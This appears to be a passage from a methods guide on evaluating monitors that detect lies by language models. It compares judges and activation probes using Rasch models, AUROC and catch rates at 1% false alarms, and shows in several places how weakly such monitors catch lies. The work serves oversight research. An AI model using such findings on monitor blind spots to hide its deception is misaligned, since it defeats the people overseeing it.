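Suppose a team compares a judge and a probe on 400 matched pairs, and a monitor succeeds on a pair when it scores the lie above its honest partner. The difficulties in this invented example are −1 for fabrications, 0 for role-play lies and 1 for false denials of knowledge. The ± figures give 95% intervals.

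| Pairs | Judge, correct | Probe, correct | Judge, skill | Probe, skill | Chance the judge is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications (150) | 92% | 84% | 1.44 ± 0.59 | 0.66 ± 0.44 | 98% |
| Role-play lies (150) | 80% | 70% | 1.39 ± 0.40 | 0.85 ± 0.35 | 98% |
| False denials (100) | 50% | 74% | 1.00 ± 0.39 | 2.05 ± 0.45 | Under 0.1% |
| All 400 | 77.0% | 76.3% | 1.24 ± 0.25 | 1.20 ± 0.24 | 60% |

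The last column comes from dividing the difference in skill by its standard error and looking up the result on the normal curve. In a Bayesian fit, it is the share of posterior draws in which the judge has the higher skill.

The judge is better than the probe on two types of lie but does no better than guessing on the third, so the two monitors look nearly equal in the bottom row. At the same success rates, 13 more false denials would put the probe ahead overall, so the 60% applies only to this mix of lies.

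The team should also give the share of lies each monitor catches at a strict threshold. Here, with thresholds that flag 1% of 2,000 separate honest answers, the judge catches 20% of the lies and the probe 34%. The remaining entries describe where the numbers came from:

| Entry | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Items | Version 2 of the test, one target model, 11 pairs dropped after label review and listed with reasons |
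| Labels | Neutral answers from the target model, checked by two people |
| Calibration pool | 19 probes and 12 transcript readers from 14 methods, all named, run in October 2026 |
| Model and scale | Rasch model, with the pool's average skill set to 0 |
| Runs and gaps | Three judge runs per transcript, averaged; ties count as failures; no missing scores |
| Data released | Every score, label, threshold and pair number |

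Releasing scores for every item lets others check the fit or try a different one. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a rigorous science of AI evaluation depends on item-level data.

Published evaluations often leave out much simpler facts. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 papers and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. Only 46–67% reported any uncertainty. Repeat runs also need checking. In Anand's experiment, the service relaying requests to the models at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8% of repeats, which made the models look perfectly consistent.

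The same experiment shows why a report should name any language model that assigned the labels. Anand had nine language models grade the answers of other systems. When a single model does the grading, adding questions can't remove the error caused by that grader favouring some systems over others. On the benchmark MT-Bench, this error limited reliability to 0.60 for graders drawn from the full panel and 0.80 for graders drawn from the six current models, however many questions the test had. A deception test with a single labelling model could have a similar limit.

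### Carrying the scale to a new test

When a team recalibrates a test on new monitors, the zero moves. Anchor items, which appear in both versions, show how far. Under the Rasch model, the analyst averages the change in the anchors' difficulties and adds it to every new skill and difficulty. Here are five invented anchors:

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
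| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.8 |

Based on each of the first four anchors, the new pool is about 0.55 units stronger than the old one. A monitor with a skill of 0.90 on the new scale therefore has a skill of 1.45 on the old one. Anchor 5 has become easier by much more than the other four, and including it would raise the monitor's estimated skill on the old scale to 1.70. Perhaps its transcript leaked into training data, or developers have learned to catch that type of lie.

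A change in an anchor's difficulty could also be due to chance. If each pool has 30 monitors and each difficulty has a standard error of 0.37, the change in one anchor's difficulty has a standard error of about 0.52. The estimated shift then has a standard error of about 0.26 with four anchors and about 0.1 with 30. Drift is easier to see in groups of anchors, such as all the false denials, than in single anchors.

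The two-parameter model also needs a new unit. One standard method sets A to the standard deviation of the anchors' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones, and then uses

θ(old) = A × θ(new) + B,

where B makes the anchors' average difficulties match. Each new discrimination is divided by A.

Changing the target model is harder because a different model answers the same question with a different lie, which makes it a different item. The link has to come from shared respondents instead, as it did when Li and colleagues joined separately calibrated parts of a benchmark. Judges can provide this link because they can read both the old and new transcripts, but probes tied to the old model's activations need a new scale.

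A scale can also stop being useful when monitors become too capable for its items. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) chose questions that were moderately hard for seven language models in August 2026. Within about six weeks, the questions were no longer moderately hard for the best models, one of which scored 91.6%. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem by generating new items near the limit of a strong model's ability and adding them to the existing Rasch scale.

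A company that hosts a judge used as a monitor may replace the model behind it without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues check for this by giving the model 40 items and comparing its estimated ability with an earlier estimate. They flag any shift larger than the smallest gap that 40 items can resolve. To catch a swap between two equally able models, they also compare individual answers with stored ones.

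### Discrimination depends on the pool

An item's discrimination measures how well it separates the monitors in the calibration pool, and those monitors may differ greatly from the ones a reader wants to compare. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a clear example of this in SWE-bench, a public leaderboard for AI agents that fix real software faults. Its main test, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 faults, and the leaderboard publishes every agent's result on each.

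The ten best agents all fixed the same 285 faults and all failed on the same 51, so only the other 164 could affect their order. Liu and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to all 134 entries and found that the faults that did not separate the top ten had a higher average discrimination than the ones that did, 2.52 against 1.82. Those faults separate weak agents from strong ones very well, but are no help in ranking the strong ones.

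The information formula explains how this happens. An item with a discrimination of 2.5 gives 1.56 units of information about a respondent whose skill matches its difficulty, but only 0.04 about one who is two units more skilled. An item with a discrimination of 1 gives 0.10 about the stronger respondent. On SWE-bench, the full test gave 2.3 times as much information about a mid-level agent as about a top-ten agent.

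If a pool of deception monitors includes many near-chance probes, items may have high discriminations because they separate working monitors from broken ones. Those items may not separate two strong judges, so a report comparing such judges should give the test's information at their level of skill and the number of items on which they disagree.

### What a skill estimate leaves out

A deployed monitor usually processes far more honest transcripts than deceptive ones. Suppose it processes 100,000 transcripts a day, 100 of which contain lies. A threshold that flags 1% of the honest transcripts produces 999 false alarms. If the monitor also flags 47 of the transcripts that contain lies, fewer than one flag in 20 is correct.

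That catch rate is the best one that Al Zami and colleagues measured. They set each threshold to flag 1% of a dataset's own honest answers, and none of their six detectors caught half the lies on any of four target models. On Qwen, none caught more than 3%. The table shows five of the detectors on Llama, where they did best:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Lies caught, 1% false alarms | Lies caught, 10% false alarms |
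|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 0.906 | 38% | 73% |
| Extended contrast | 0.899 | 47% | 77% |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 21% | 56% |
| Original role-play contrast | 0.798 | 34% | 58% |
| Instruction probe | 0.778 | 32% | 66% |

The knowledge direction has a higher AUROC than the instruction probe but catches a third fewer lies at a 1% false positive rate. A skill estimate based on matched pairs would probably not show this difference either, because, like AUROC, it measures how often a lie scores higher than an honest answer. The catch rate at 1% depends on the few honest answers with the highest scores, because they determine where the threshold is set.

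*Aletheia's Quest* shows how much the choice of measure can matter in a competition. The organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC. EleutherAI published both measures for the baselines, and on Qwen's transcripts in Iris the switch changed which baseline came first:

| Baseline, Iris, Qwen's transcripts | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up probe | 0.989 | 0.818 |
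| Judge | 0.964 | 0.828 |
| Mean-activation probe | 0.950 | 0.635 |

If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible balanced accuracy is Φ(d′/2). For the mean-activation probe that would be about 0.88, so a badly placed threshold probably accounts for most of its shortfall. Developers can fix a threshold more easily than a poor ranking, which is a reason to report the two separately.

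### The case for simpler methods

IRT is usually unnecessary for finding out which monitor is better. If every monitor judges every transcript, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as percentage correct does. The two-parameter model also gives similar results when the pool is large and varied. On SWE-bench, for example, estimated skill had a correlation of 0.971 with the plain score.

A paired test also gives the uncertainty without a model of skill. Suppose the judge and the probe in the invented report disagree on 139 of the 400 pairs, with the judge right on 71 and the probe on 68. McNemar's test uses only these disagreements. For a significant result, the gap has to be at least

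1.96 × √139 = 23,

and it is 3. Converting this result to a probability in the same way as before gives the judge a 60% chance of being better, which is the figure the Rasch model gave.

For AUROC, the analyst can do the same with a paired bootstrap. They draw transcripts at random with replacement, recalculate both monitors' AUROCs on the same draw, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. Using this method, Al Zami and colleagues found that their combination beat the instruction probe by 0.128 on Llama (95% interval 0.112 to 0.145). Its lead over the extended contrast was 0.007 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.018). These intervals apply to the five datasets tested, not to other kinds of lie.

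An analyst who wants skill and difficulty on one scale can fit a two-way additive model to a table of d′ values:

d′ = overall average + monitor effect + dataset effect + residual.

An additive model of ten monitors and eight datasets has 17 parameters, while an item-level model might need a thousand. The fit works with missing cells if enough monitors and datasets overlap, and the residuals show where a single skill value per monitor doesn't explain the scores. For the baseline judge and EleutherAI's black-box entry on Iris and Notus, all four residuals have a magnitude of 0.35, more than eight times their standard error. These four cells are enough to show that the additive model is clearly wrong there.

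The residuals need checking even when the fit looks excellent. Liu and colleagues fitted an additive model to SWE-bench scores, with one effect for the language model and one for the scaffold, the software around the language model. The additive model explained 98.9% of the variance, but it had 16 parameters for 20 cells. In six of nine tests in a separate analysis, the advantage of one scaffold over another depended on the language model.

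Dropping saturated datasets makes a table easier to read but doesn't make the comparison more precise. When Liu and colleagues removed the faults that all or none of the top 20 agents had fixed, the spread of the top 30 scores more than doubled. McNemar's test still couldn't distinguish the agents in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs, because those faults had never affected its results.

Simple methods are also easier to explain and challenge. FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023) describes how the US trucking regulator has picked companies for safety interventions since 2010. The National Academy of Sciences had promoted an IRT model for this purpose, but FreightWaves reported that the regulator rejected it as "overly complex" and chose to improve its existing system. The developer of a low-ranked monitor can recalculate an AUROC in minutes, but would need the whole response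 matrix to check a fitted skill estimate. Because the pools are small, many of the item parameters used to calculate that estimate would also be unreliable.

### What IRT adds

Plain averages can be unreliable when monitors take different tests. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated systems with known abilities, removed some of their results, and compared each method's ranking with the true one. When the missing results depended on item difficulty, so that some systems were scored mostly on easy items, the rank correlation between plain averages and true ability fell as low as 0.24. When results were missing at random, it never fell below 0.77. The correlation for IRT stayed above 0.99 whether the difficulty-related gaps were mild or extreme.

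These conditions favoured IRT. Kang generated the data from the same two-parameter model used to analyse them, with 100 trials in every observed cell, and compared IRT only with the plain average. An additive fit on d′ would also have adjusted for which tests each system took, so the simulation is stronger evidence for adjusting for difficulty than for using IRT in particular.

The additive fit gives no estimates for single items, though, so it can't be used to find a wrong label, choose 50 informative transcripts out of 1,000, or compare monitors that judged different transcripts from one source. Weighting items by discrimination may also help with scoring. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) suggests that it could reduce both the influence of mislabelled items and the noise in comparisons of similar models. That depends on good estimates of discrimination, which small pools rarely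 provide.

*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) offers a compromise for coding agents, an IRT model that treats the language model, the scaffold and their combination as random effects. A single fit estimates how much each contributes, tests whether the effects are additive, and gives standard errors. A study of deception monitors could use the method and the target model in place of the language model and the scaffold. The analysis also follows advice from Jiang and colleagues to simulate data from the fitted model, refit the model to those data, and check whether it recovers the parameters. Any small study can run the same check.

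### Which to use

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Every monitor judged every transcript, and the aim is to rank them | Tables by dataset, with paired intervals |
| The aim is to choose a monitor for deployment | Lies caught at the intended false-alarm rate, by type of lie |
| Some monitors skipped whole datasets, but enough overlap remains | Additive fit on d′, with its residuals |
| Monitors judged different transcripts within a dataset | Rasch model |
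| The aim is to shorten the test, check labels or carry a scale to a new version | Rasch model, with separate discriminations only if they predict held-out methods better |
| No shared items or monitors connect the results | None of these; run some monitors on both tests |

Kang advises always publishing the plain average beside the IRT ranking. If every monitor judged every item and the two differ, the difference comes from how the fitted model weights the items. The analyst should then check the most heavily weighted items before trusting the IRT ranking.
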